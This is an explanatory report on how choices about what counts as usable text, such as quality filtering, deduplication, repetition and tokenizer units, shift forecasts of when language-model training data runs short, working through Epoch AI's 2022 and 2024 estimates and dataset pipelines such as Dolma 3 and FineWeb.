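# What Counts as Usable Training Data, and How the Definition Changes Forecasts of When Data Runs Short

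## What is being counted, and what it means for data to run short

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, and each generation has trained on several times more of it than the last. The amount of text people have written grows far more slowly. Forecasts of when AI developers will run short of training data compare supply with demand. The supply, called the stock, is the amount of data that exists and meets a stated definition at a stated date. The demand is the size of the datasets developers train on. The forecast date is the year when demand catches up with the stock.

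Forecast dates differ widely, even within one paper. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a forecast from the research institute Epoch AI, gave a median date of 2024 for "high-quality" text, meaning sources such as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. For text of every quality, it gave 2032 if datasets kept growing at their historical rate and 2040 if growth followed the expected supply of computing power. Counting all text instead of only high-quality text therefore made the date about eight years later on the first projection and sixteen years later on the second. A revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the 2024 date to 2028.

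### Tokens, and how much text they hold

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model learns by predicting each token from those before it. Developers usually state the size of a dataset in tokens, and 100 words of English make roughly 125 tokens.

The conversion between bytes and tokens is loose. In the appendices to the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues put common tokenizers at 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte, where one unaccented Latin letter takes up one byte. A terabyte of text could therefore hold anywhere from 200 billion to 500 billion tokens. Using OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, they found 4.4 characters per token on English web pages, 3.8 on program code and 2.1 on modern Chinese poetry.

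They concluded that the choice of tokenizer hardly matters. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) disagree in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*. They ran ten tokenizers over eight kinds of text and found differences of 20 to 50% on most of them, and of 100% on emoji and long strings of digits. They also tested the common rule of 0.75 words per token. On the 10,000 most frequent English words, some tokenizers were well above that figure and others were near 0.6. On words drawn at random from a dictionary database, the range was 0.35 to 0.45. A 50% gap is large when comparing the prices of two models, but it shifts a forecast date by about half a year at most. The gap is smaller still on ordinary English. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports between 4.43 and 4.68 bytes per token for three current tokenizers on English web text.

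The number of tokens per word depends more on the language than on the tokenizer. According to *Tokka-Bench* (2026), the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss models uses 1.3 tokens per word in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German, while the tokenizer of the 2019 model GPT-2 averaged 7.5 per Hindi word. An estimate of the worldwide data stock in tokens therefore depends on which tokenizer the estimator assumed. Counting in bytes would avoid this problem.

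A second ambiguity is whether repeats count. Our World in Data (2026) defines the size of a training dataset as the number of distinct data points, which for text means unique tokens. Tokens seen are all the tokens processed in training, including repeats. A developer who makes four full passes, or epochs, over 5 trillion unique tokens trains on 20 trillion tokens seen. Stock estimates are measured in unique tokens, but the formulas that predict demand use tokens seen. A forecaster who compares the two without correcting for repeats will overstate demand fourfold in this example.

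### How much data a model needs

A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They then fitted a formula:

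L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens seen in training, and A, B, a and b are constants set by the fit. E is the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added when a model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training on too little text, and it shrinks as the amount of text grows. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula treats every token as new to the model.

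Compute-optimal training minimises L for a fixed amount of computation. Parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. Under this rule, a tenfold rise in computation requires about 3.2 times as much data (the square root of ten), compared with only 1.8 times under an older scaling law. If developers had kept following the older law, demand for text would be growing about half as fast for the same growth in computation.

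The advice has held up reasonably well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other teams have also found that tokens and parameters should grow at roughly the same rate. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original parameter counts could be read in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2%, and found that each gave a ratio of nearly 20 tokens per parameter. But the rule is for one kind of model. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises with the number of experts.

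The unit of measurement is also open to question. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models in which they could set the average token length. The best ratio of training data to parameters stayed nearly constant in bytes, at about 60 per parameter, but changed when measured in tokens. A developer who adopts longer tokens will therefore report fewer tokens while using up just as much text.

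A more serious weakness is that the formula simply adds the two terms. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that this misjudges the loss when model size and data are far out of proportion. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the additive formula gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, whereas empirical fits give 20 to 40. A forecaster who used it at that scale would overestimate demand for data by a factor of three to four.

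Developers also often overtrain, using more tokens than the compute-optimal number, because a smaller model costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Overtraining increases the demand for data by less than it increases this ratio. With computation fixed, a fivefold higher ratio requires a smaller model as well as a larger dataset, so the dataset grows only by the square root of five, about 2.2 times.

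### Three events that people call running out

Epoch AI forecasts the date of full utilisation, when a single training dataset is as large as the stock. Data are a binding constraint when more data would improve a model but more computation on the same data would improve it little or not at all. A halt in progress means that models stop improving. News reports tend to treat these three as the same thing, though none of them implies the next.

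Developers who have trained on all their data once are not necessarily limited by data, because they can train on it again. A commenter on the forum post *the data wall is important* makes this argument, saying that the "data wall" is not about literally running out and that public text, with repeats, would be enough for training runs costing $100 billion. But in experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, Lovelace and colleagues found that further passes over the data do harm after a certain point.

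Data can also limit training long before all of it has been used. Lovelace and colleagues grant that raw text is abundant but still call data the bottleneck today, because high-quality text is scarce. They note that datasets in mathematics, code and languages with little written material are often orders of magnitude smaller than the available computation could use.

Progress could continue on a fixed dataset because a developer can keep adding parameters, which shrinks A/N^a in the loss formula and leaves B/D^b unchanged. In one of the fits by Hoffmann and colleagues, limited model size accounts for 46% of the reducible loss (the part above the floor E) at the compute-optimal point, and limited data accounts for the other 54%. An infinitely large model would remove the 46%. Since the reducible loss of compute-optimal models falls roughly as computation to the power of −0.15, that reduction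 is equivalent to about a 60-fold increase in computation with unlimited data. Villalobos and colleagues find a similar gain, equivalent to up to a 100-fold increase, for a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Achieving it would take 100 to 1,000 times more actual computation, which they estimate would allow three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau.

Those years are a rough guess. Videau and colleagues found the additive formula unreliable in lopsided cases like this one, where a huge model is trained on a fixed dataset. They also found that extra parameters help less when the data do not grow too. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because the calculation leaves out every source of improvement except size. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue credits much of the past year's visible progress to data collected specifically for training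 and to custom training tasks, neither of which appears in a count of web text.

### Turning a disputed factor into years

Estimates of the stock can differ by a factor of a hundred, which sounds as if it would make any date meaningless. It does not, because datasets grow exponentially. Let the largest dataset grow by g orders of magnitude a year and the stock by s. If one definition makes the stock k times larger than another, the date of full utilisation moves back by

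years = log10(k) / (g − s)

In the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimate g at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 2.4. They estimate that the stock grows by 0 to 10% a year, which makes s at most 0.04. Epoch AI has also published a faster growth rate for language datasets, 3.7 times a year, or 0.57 orders of magnitude.

| Factor k in the stock | Years, g = 0.38, stock constant | Years, g = 0.38, stock growing 10% a year | Years, g = 0.57, stock constant |
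|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 3.5 |

The same arithmetic works for demand, except that higher demand brings the date forward. Fivefold overtraining multiplies the dataset by 2.2, which should bring the date forward by 0.9 years. Villalobos and colleagues, using a full model of developers' costs and revenues, moved it from 2028 to 2027. The rule fits the 2022 paper less well. That paper's median stock for text of every quality was about 82 times its high-quality stock, and its datasets grew by about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. The rule puts the dates when the two stocks run out 9.6 years apart, while the published medians on the historical trend are 7.9 years apart. Some of that difference probably comes from the wide ranges used in the paper's projections, since the median of many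 simulated dates need not equal a date calculated from medians.

The rule also assumes steady growth. If datasets grow more slowly, every factor in the table corresponds to more years, so the choice of definition has a larger effect on the forecast.

### The choices inside a definition

The factors k come from a handful of decisions, and a forecaster makes all of them, whether or not the paper mentions each one.

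| Choice | A narrow count takes in | A wide count takes in |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Text that passes a quality filter, a rule or classifier that discards unhelpful pages | All text |
| Duplication | One copy of each passage | Every copy |
| Repetition | Each unique token once | An allowance for further epochs |
| Origin | Human writing | Synthetic data, which models write or rewrite, as well |
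| Permission | Text that owners and the law let developers use | Anything a developer can reach |
| Language | English, or a few large languages | All languages |
| Medium | Public text | Images, video, audio and private messages too |

Forecasters often adjust for quality and repetition together. The effective stock is the amount of text left after removing low-quality text, plus an allowance for repeated use. The 2024 revision estimates it at about 300 trillion tokens. Repeated and machine-written text also need a common measure, because they are not always worth as much as new human writing. A fresh-equivalent token is the amount of such text that lowers a model's error as much as one token of new human writing would.

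When two choices about what to count are independent, their effects on the size of the stock multiply, and the years they add to the forecast are summed. Admitting five times more text moves the date 1.8 years later, and letting each token count twice moves it another 0.8 years, so a definition that does both enlarges the stock tenfold and moves the date 2.6 years later. But the choices often overlap. If a spam page exists in a thousand copies, either the quality filter or deduplication (the removal of exact and near copies) removes them, depending on which the developer runs first. A forecaster who applies the two reductions separately will subtract the same pages twice.

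## How Epoch AI estimated the stock of text, and why its date moved

In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *chinchilla's wild implications*, a LessWrong post, that developers who followed the compute-optimal rule would soon be short of text. As Villalobos and colleagues summarise the argument, there was too little high-quality text to train a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. That limit is about 112 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens. Later that year, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how fast the stock of text and the training datasets were each growing, and used those rates to project when text would run short.

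### The 2022 estimates

Epoch AI used five methods to estimate the stock of text, regardless of quality. One starts from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training data.

| Method | Main assumption | Median, in trillions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech and writing | People produce 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and devices record 0.5 to 50% of them | 146,000 |
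| Internet users | Each user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year | 2,010 |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs account for 5 to 40% of new text online | 441 |
| Indexed web | Search engines list tens of billions of pages, with 500 to 50,000 words each | 221 |
| Common Crawl | About half the text in each monthly crawl is new | 96 |

The medians differ by a factor of about 1,500. The combined estimate was 741 trillion words, with a 90% interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues put little trust in the upper end, which came from the two most theoretical methods, and they interpreted the interval by considering who would collect the text. A single rich company such as Google could probably get about 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together might have 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort, lasting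 years, to record every text message, phone call and video meeting. Much of the uncertainty about how much text exists therefore depends on whose text the forecaster means to count.

For high-quality text they worked from recipes. They examined three datasets that developers had assembled for large models: the Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the training set of Google's PaLM. About half of the material was text scraped from the web. Books made up 15 to 20%, scientific papers 10 to 20%, and code and news less than 10% each. They then estimated how much digitised text existed in the categories that are easiest to count:

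- books, 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words
- scientific papers, 0.6 to 1 trillion words
- public code, 0.3 to 4.2 trillion "words"

Finally, they assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30 to 50% of an ideal dataset, and scaled up. The result was 9 trillion words, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

That assumption largely determined the estimate, because it set everything else, mainly web text, at a fixed share of the total. The web could therefore add only one to two times as much text as the books, papers and code, however many good pages it held.

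The paper's exhaustion dates, with 90% intervals, were these:

| Stock | If datasets keep growing at the historical rate | If datasets grow with computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.6 to 2025.8) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| All text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

Switching between the historical and compute-based projections of demand moves the exhaustion date for all text by eight years, but the date for high-quality text by less than half a year. The largest dataset in 2022 held 2 trillion words and the high-quality stock was only 4.5 times larger, so the projections had little time to diverge. They also measure slightly different quantities, since the historical projection counts unique words and the compute-based one counts words seen in training.

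Datasets did pass the estimated stock of high-quality text when predicted. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which exceeded the estimate of 9 trillion words. This did not show that good text had run out, because the method behind the estimate had become outdated.

The forecasters also had not predicted that progress would stall in 2024. In *Will we run out of ML data*, their web summary of the paper, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040. They got that number by polling some of Epoch AI's staff and taking the geometric mean of the answers.

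### Sizing the web through Google

For the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues replaced their earlier method with an estimate of the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list. They used Google's index as the measure and inferred its size from search results, using a method that van den Bosch and colleagues had published in 2016.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index from how often certain words appear on the web. If a word appears on one in every 1,000 pages of a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. For the sample, they used RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of English web pages. They chose 100 "pivot words", spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from common to rare, and looked up Google's count for each.

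The estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages, a mean of 330 billion, and a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. Common Crawl, by comparison, has 75 billion unique addresses. Word frequencies change over time, so the team repeated the calculation with samples of the web from different years between 2013 and 2021, and the results differed by less than 10%.

The interval shows how much the estimates vary from word to word. It would not reveal an error in Google's counts that affected every word equally, and there is some reason to suspect such an error. Villalobos and colleagues took their counts from Google's programming interface. The ordinary search page, which the 2016 study used, reports about half as many results for the same words.

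The next step turns pages into tokens:

raw stock = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

The result is 510 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 tokens for each of the 250 billion pages. At 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte, the average page would hold 4 to 10 kilobytes of plain text, or around 1,600 English words. The number of pages is by far the least certain of the three factors, and the top of its interval is twelve times the bottom. At the 2024 growth rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, that interval corresponds to a 2.8-year range in the forecast date.

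### From raw text to effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues then assumed that developers would keep 10 to 40% of the raw text after filtering for quality, a range they took from work on data pruning and on filtered web datasets such as RefinedWeb. They also allowed for repetition, by up to a factor of five, because Muennighoff and colleagues had found that training on the same text for several epochs does little harm. In their web summary, Villalobos and colleagues give the gain from repetition as two to five times.

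Multiplying this out with the low, middle and high values gives:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock, trillions of tokens | 510 | 510 | 510 |
| Share kept for quality | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Allowance for repetition | 2 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Effective stock, trillions of tokens | 102 | 326 | 1,020 |

The middle column is close to the published estimate of 300 trillion, and the outer columns match its 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The match is partly luck, because two simplifications in the table offset each other to some extent. Leaving out the uncertainty in the page count narrows the range, while combining extreme values of the other two factors, which would rarely occur together, widens it.

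Only about 100 trillion of the 300 trillion effective tokens are distinct text. The rest accounts for repeated training on that text, so a developer who plans several epochs over 300 trillion tokens counts the repetition twice.

The paper's forecast chart shows a stock of about 400 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues do not explain why this differs from the 300 trillion in the web summary. The two figures probably describe different years. The 300 trillion estimate is for 2024, while the chart marks the point in 2028 when datasets become as large as the stock. A stock of 300 trillion tokens that grows by 7% a year reaches 393 trillion in four years.

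Another of their estimates supports this reading. They expect the crossing to come with a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D FLOP, and compute-optimal training sets N = D/20, which gives 0.3 × D². A run of that size therefore needs about 410 trillion tokens. With only 300 trillion, the largest compute-optimal run would be 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP.

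### Why 2024 became 2028

Villalobos and colleagues attribute the later date to two findings. The first is that carefully filtered web text trains models at least as well as books and papers do. Because there is far more web text, they say, this raised the estimated high-quality stock fivefold, from about 10 trillion tokens. The second is that developers can train on the same data more than once, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

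Together these factors multiply to between 10 and 25, but the estimate rose about 30-fold, from 10 trillion to 300 trillion. The fivefold figure seems too low, because keeping 20% of 510 trillion raw tokens leaves 102 trillion, ten times the old estimate, before any allowance for repetition.

Their explanation also covers only supply, although their estimate of demand had changed too. In 2022 they estimated that datasets were growing by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 16 months. In 2024 they raised that to 0.38, which means doubling roughly every nine and a half months. The largest dataset in late 2022 had 2 trillion words, or about 2.5 trillion tokens. Growing from that size, a dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2031 at the older rate and in spring 2028 at the newer one. If the team had revised only the supply, the date would have moved by about seven years instead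 of four.

Some of the apparent change comes from different units and intervals. The 2022 paper counts words and the revision counts tokens, so the old stock of 9 trillion words is 11 trillion tokens. The date ranges can't be compared directly because the 2022 paper uses 90% intervals, while the revision's range of 2026 to 2032 is an 80% interval and would be wider at 90%. The revision also uses a 95% interval for the page count and a 90% interval for the effective stock.

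### Demand, and what overtraining does to it

The 2028 date comes from a mixture of two projections of demand for training data. One extrapolates the past growth in dataset size. The other projects the compute available for the largest training run and derives the compute-optimal dataset size from it. If compute grows fourfold a year, that size doubles each year, somewhat slower than the historical trend.

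A reader can check the result by hand. Llama 3, released in the spring of 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the effective stock. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, a dataset that size would grow twentyfold in 3.4 years and equal the effective stock in late 2027.

Compute-optimal training is a poor description of what developers do, however, since many of them overtrain. To find out how far overtraining might go, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer who wants to maximise profit. The developer has a fixed amount of computation to divide between training a model and running it for customers, and chooses the number of parameters, the amount of data and the price. Customers buy I tokens of output:

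I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h)

L is the reducible loss, which is lower for better models, and P is the price per token. The exponents r and h set how strongly customers respond to quality and price, respectively, and I₀ is a constant. When customers are sensitive to price, the developer gains by training a small, cheap model on more data to make up for the lost quality.

| r | h | Best policy for the developer | Date of full utilisation |
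|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | Close to compute-optimal | 2028 |
| 7 | 2 | About 5-fold overtraining | 2027 |
| 10 | 2.4 | About 100-fold overtraining at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, rising with computation | 2025 |

The same model shows whether data or computation is the limit. A developer with 10^27 FLOP for training and 100 trillion tokens would use only 58 trillion of the tokens in compute-optimal training, so computation would run out first. Fivefold overtraining raises the requirement 2.2 times, to about 130 trillion tokens, so data would run out first.

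Villalobos and colleagues chose the values of r and h rather than measuring them. They reasoned that r must be above about 7, since otherwise profit would not rise with training computation, and that h should be above 1, because customers spend less on most goods when the price goes up. Within those limits, they tried different values to see how the results changed. The dates are also less comparable than they look in a table. The caption to the web summary's chart of the three policies gives a range of 2025 to 2030, not 2025 to 2028. The chart probably uses only the compute-based projection, whereas the date of 2028 comes from the mixture.

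Practice in 2024 had already gone beyond the middle scenario. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 214 tokens per parameter, 11 times the compute-optimal ratio. If the largest models are trained at the same ratio, their datasets will be about three times larger than compute-optimal ones, and full utilisation will come 1.3 to 1.4 years before 2028. The published date of 2027 therefore matched developers' practice better than the 2028 date did.

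### Press accounts of the forecast

The forecast reached a wide public through an Associated Press story of 6 June 2024. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text*, wrote that AI systems could soon run out of the tens of trillions of words people have written and shared online. "Tens of trillions" fits only the distinct text left after filtering, around 80 trillion words, and the raw estimate is about 400 trillion.

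Cheddar's *AI gold rush for chatbot data could run out of human-written text*, a reprint of the same story, makes a more serious mistake about why the date moved later. It credits new techniques that let researchers make better use of their data and sometimes "overtrain" on the same sources multiple times, which confuses overtraining with repetition. Overtraining gives a model more tokens per parameter, which raises demand and makes the date earlier, by about a year in the fivefold scenario. Repetition stretches the supply and makes the date later, by 0.8 to 1.8 years for an allowance of two to five. Silicon Canals avoids this confusion, explaining that further passes over the same books and websites do not create new human observations.

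Cheddar also gives the earlier forecast as a 2026 cutoff, which agrees with the 2022 paper's abstract, where high-quality text runs out "likely before 2026". Epoch AI's own account of the revision starts from the median forecast, 2024. The revision therefore looks like a delay of either two years or four, depending on which date a journalist used.

### Training on a fixed stock

Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecast's co-authors, told the Associated Press, in the story Cheddar reprinted, that developers who hit the limit "can't really scale up" their models "efficiently anymore". They can still scale up inefficiently, and Villalobos and colleagues used a toy model to estimate how much that would achieve. The three to six further years of slowing progress come from that model.

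Epoch AI holds the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and keeps adding parameters, so only the model-size term of the loss formula, A/N^a, shrinks. The exponent a is about 0.35, so ten times more parameters divide this term by 2.2. Training also takes ten times more computation, since the amount of data stays the same.

In the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, the model-size term starts at 46% of the reducible loss. With unlimited data, reducible loss falls as computation to the power of −0.15.

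| Computation, relative to the start | Reducible loss, data fixed | Reducible loss, data unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 75 | 71 |
| 100 | 63 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 35 |

The first tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss nearly as much on fixed data as it would with new text. The second removes 15% of the remaining loss instead of 29%, and the third only 8%. However large the model becomes, the loss never falls below 54. If computation grows fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase would take 3.3 years and a thousandfold increase five, which is roughly where the three to six years come from. Villalobos and colleagues used constants from a later re-analysis of the Chinchilla experiments, so their curve differs somewhat from this one.

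### Where the estimate could be wrong

The whole 2024 estimate depends on Google's index being a fair measure of the web. One piece of outside evidence about the index comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a government lawyer suggested to Pandurang Nayak, Google's vice-president for search, that the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak did not know the specific number but answered "maybe". His answer hardly confirms the figure, though 400 billion lies well inside the interval of 100 to 1,200 billion.

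Nayak also said that Google's index had shrunk during one period. A bigger index is not necessarily better, Nayak explained, because it may fill up with junk, and Google can improve an index by removing junk rather than enlarging it.

Villalobos and colleagues had not settled why the size of Google's index has moved up and down around a stable average over the past decade, even though the number of internet users grows by 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%. They offered three possible explanations. Old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that between 2 and 16% of links break each year. Google may keep the index within a fixed range for cost or engineering reasons. Or both Google and Common Crawl may miss much of the growth because it is happening outside the West. Nayak's testimony fits the second explanation, that Google manages the index's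 size.

If so, the index includes only what Google considers worth storing, and the web outside it could be growing without being counted. The quality adjustment would also be doubtful, because Villalobos and colleagues took their 10 to 40% from datasets filtered from raw crawls. If Google has already discarded much of the junk, applying the same percentage to its index discounts some of that junk twice and makes the estimate of the effective stock too low.

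Duplicate text could make the estimate too high. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a follow-up Epoch AI published later in 2024, describes the roughly 500 trillion tokens of the indexed web as what remains after deduplication. But the pivot-word method counts pages and has no step for removing copies, so that description is correct only to the extent that Google had already excluded them from its index.

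Google can read its own index, while other developers have to crawl the web themselves or start from Common Crawl. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a blogger's independent estimate, notes that Common Crawl has had only about $4 million in funding over roughly 15 years. Common Crawl misses PDF files, pages behind a login and pages that have to be rendered in a browser. The blogger expects Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic could build something as complete as Google's index, given time. Epoch AI estimates that existing collections such as Common Crawl hold about 100 trillion tokens of text, a fifth of the indexed web.

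The estimate also took the web's mix of languages from Common Crawl. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet puts the English share of the web at around 20%. Because the pivot words came from an English collection, using the lower share would make the estimate of the web's size 2.25 times larger. Villalobos and colleagues say this difference is too small to change their conclusions significantly.

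In years, at 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, the doubts come to this:

| Change to the estimate | Factor in the stock | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from Google's ordinary search page | 0.5 | 0.8 years earlier |
| An index of 400 billion pages | 1.6 | 0.5 years later |
| English at 20% of the web | 2.25 | 0.9 years later |
| Common Crawl only | 0.2 | 1.8 years earlier |
| A stock growing 10% a year, compared with none | 1.4 by the date of full utilisation | 0.4 years later |

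Only the restriction to Common Crawl moves the date by more than a year. The growth of the stock hardly matters because datasets grow so much faster. The first two rows both concern the size of the index, so a forecaster has to choose between them. The table has no row for the real size of the quality adjustment, which could matter as much as any of these because its range spans a factor of four.

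### Other estimates, and revisions since 2024

A month before Epoch AI's revision, the blog Educating Silicon used the size of existing datasets to estimate that there are 60 to 160 trillion tokens of high-quality web text across all languages. Epoch AI's comparable figure, after filtering for quality but before allowing for repetition, is 51 to 204 trillion. The two ranges agree well, although the blogger calls the reasoning behind the blog's estimate extremely crude.

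That figure includes a guess that 30 to 75 trillion tokens of useful English text lie outside Common Crawl. This is two to five times the size of FineWeb, a filtered English dataset of 15 trillion tokens in which the builders deliberately left many duplicates. If the guess also counts duplicates, the amount of unique text is much smaller. Educating Silicon sets the upper limit for public text at 100 to 200 trillion tokens, including harder-to-reach sources such as books and court documents. By the same account, each generation of models has needed ten times more data than the last. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, so the limit leaves room for one more tenfold increase but not two.

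In its 2024 follow-up, Epoch AI estimated an effective stock of 500 trillion tokens, which is not quite consistent with its earlier figure of 300 trillion. It divided the stock by five to account for quality and multiplied it by five to allow for repetition, so the two adjustments cancel out. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the repetition factor, which was about three in the middle of the earlier range. The larger stock is enough for a compute-optimal run of up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach the limit in about five years, around 2029.

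In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gave the stock of public human text as 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, the same range as the 90% interval from the year before. It also kept the conclusion that, on current trends, a single training run could use all of this text before 2030, especially if developers overtrain. The report puts dataset growth at 2.7 times a year, up slightly from 2.4 in the 2024 revision. At the new rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in 3.0 years instead of 3.4.

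In the same report, Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that the trend will last. Developers are putting more of their computation into training models to reason, which takes much less human-written text, so Epoch AI expects that datasets of human text may grow more slowly in the coming years. Slower growth would delay full utilisation even if the stock stayed the same size. The more recent items on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, from April to November 2026, are mostly about chips, data centres and spending on computation, and none of them revises the estimate of the stock.

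## What dataset builders keep after filtering and removing copies

Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 to 40% of web text is good enough to train on. Teams that build training datasets can measure this share because they count the pages they start with and what remains after each step. Most of them start from Common Crawl, yet their English datasets range from 1.3 trillion tokens to more than 18 trillion. If datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, the difference between the smallest and largest shifts the forecast date by three years.

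### From a raw crawl to a training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives page counts for most of the steps in building its dataset, Dolma 3. The team combined 104 Common Crawl crawls, up to the end of 2024.

| Step | Pages left, billions | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from all crawls | 252.6 | 100% |
| Rules and a language filter | 38.8 | 15.4% |
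| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 5.1% |
| Removal of near copies | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 | 1.2% |

Extraction comes first because a saved web page is mostly code. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a page's full size is 10 to 20 times that of its plain text. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these still contain many menus and other boilerplate. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained two models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 28 billion tokens each. The first used the ready-made files, and the second used text they extracted from the same archive with a better tool. The second model did clearly better.

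A small classifier then guesses the language of each page, and most builders keep only English. The share that remains depends on whether it is measured in pages or tokens. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, had 48% of pages left after this step. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that a similar filter kept 28.2% of tokens. Part of the gap is probably because many other languages need more tokens per word than English, so English makes up a smaller share of tokens than of pages.

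Builders then apply rules, many of which DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, to discard pages that are very short, repetitive or contain too many symbols. For *CuraWeb*, a dataset from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the usual rules would have kept 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion pages. One rule requires 80% of characters to be letters, which throws out pages full of formulas. After they dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted mathematics, science and code, 34.2 billion pages passed. They then filtered these with a model that scored the writing, which left 23.2 billion, 1.8 times what the usual rules alone would have kept.

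Some filtering rules discard far more text than their benefit justifies. The builders of FineWeb tested a rule from an older dataset, C4, that deletes every line without closing punctuation. It gave the largest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, but removed about 30% of all tokens. The other C4 rules together gave a larger gain and removed only 7%. *FLUX* (2026) describes how filters also waste good text by discarding a whole page because some of its lines are bad. Removing only the bad lines and applying a new quality filter produced a dataset that trained better 530-million-parameter models than two standard datasets did.

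The last step ranks the remaining pages by quality. The Olmo team trained a classifier to distinguish chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text, and used it to sort the pages of each topic into 20 quality bands. They dropped the lowest bands and repeated the highest up to seven times. The pool held 8.1 trillion tokens before this selection, and the web part of the finished mix has 4.5 trillion, including repeats. If the 3.15 billion pages in that part are of average length, they hold about 2.7 trillion unique tokens, and the model trained on each one 1.7 times on average. A forecaster could cite 8.1, 4.5 or 2.7 trillion tokens from this one dataset, and using the highest figure instead of the lowest moves the forecast date when data runs short 1.3 years later.

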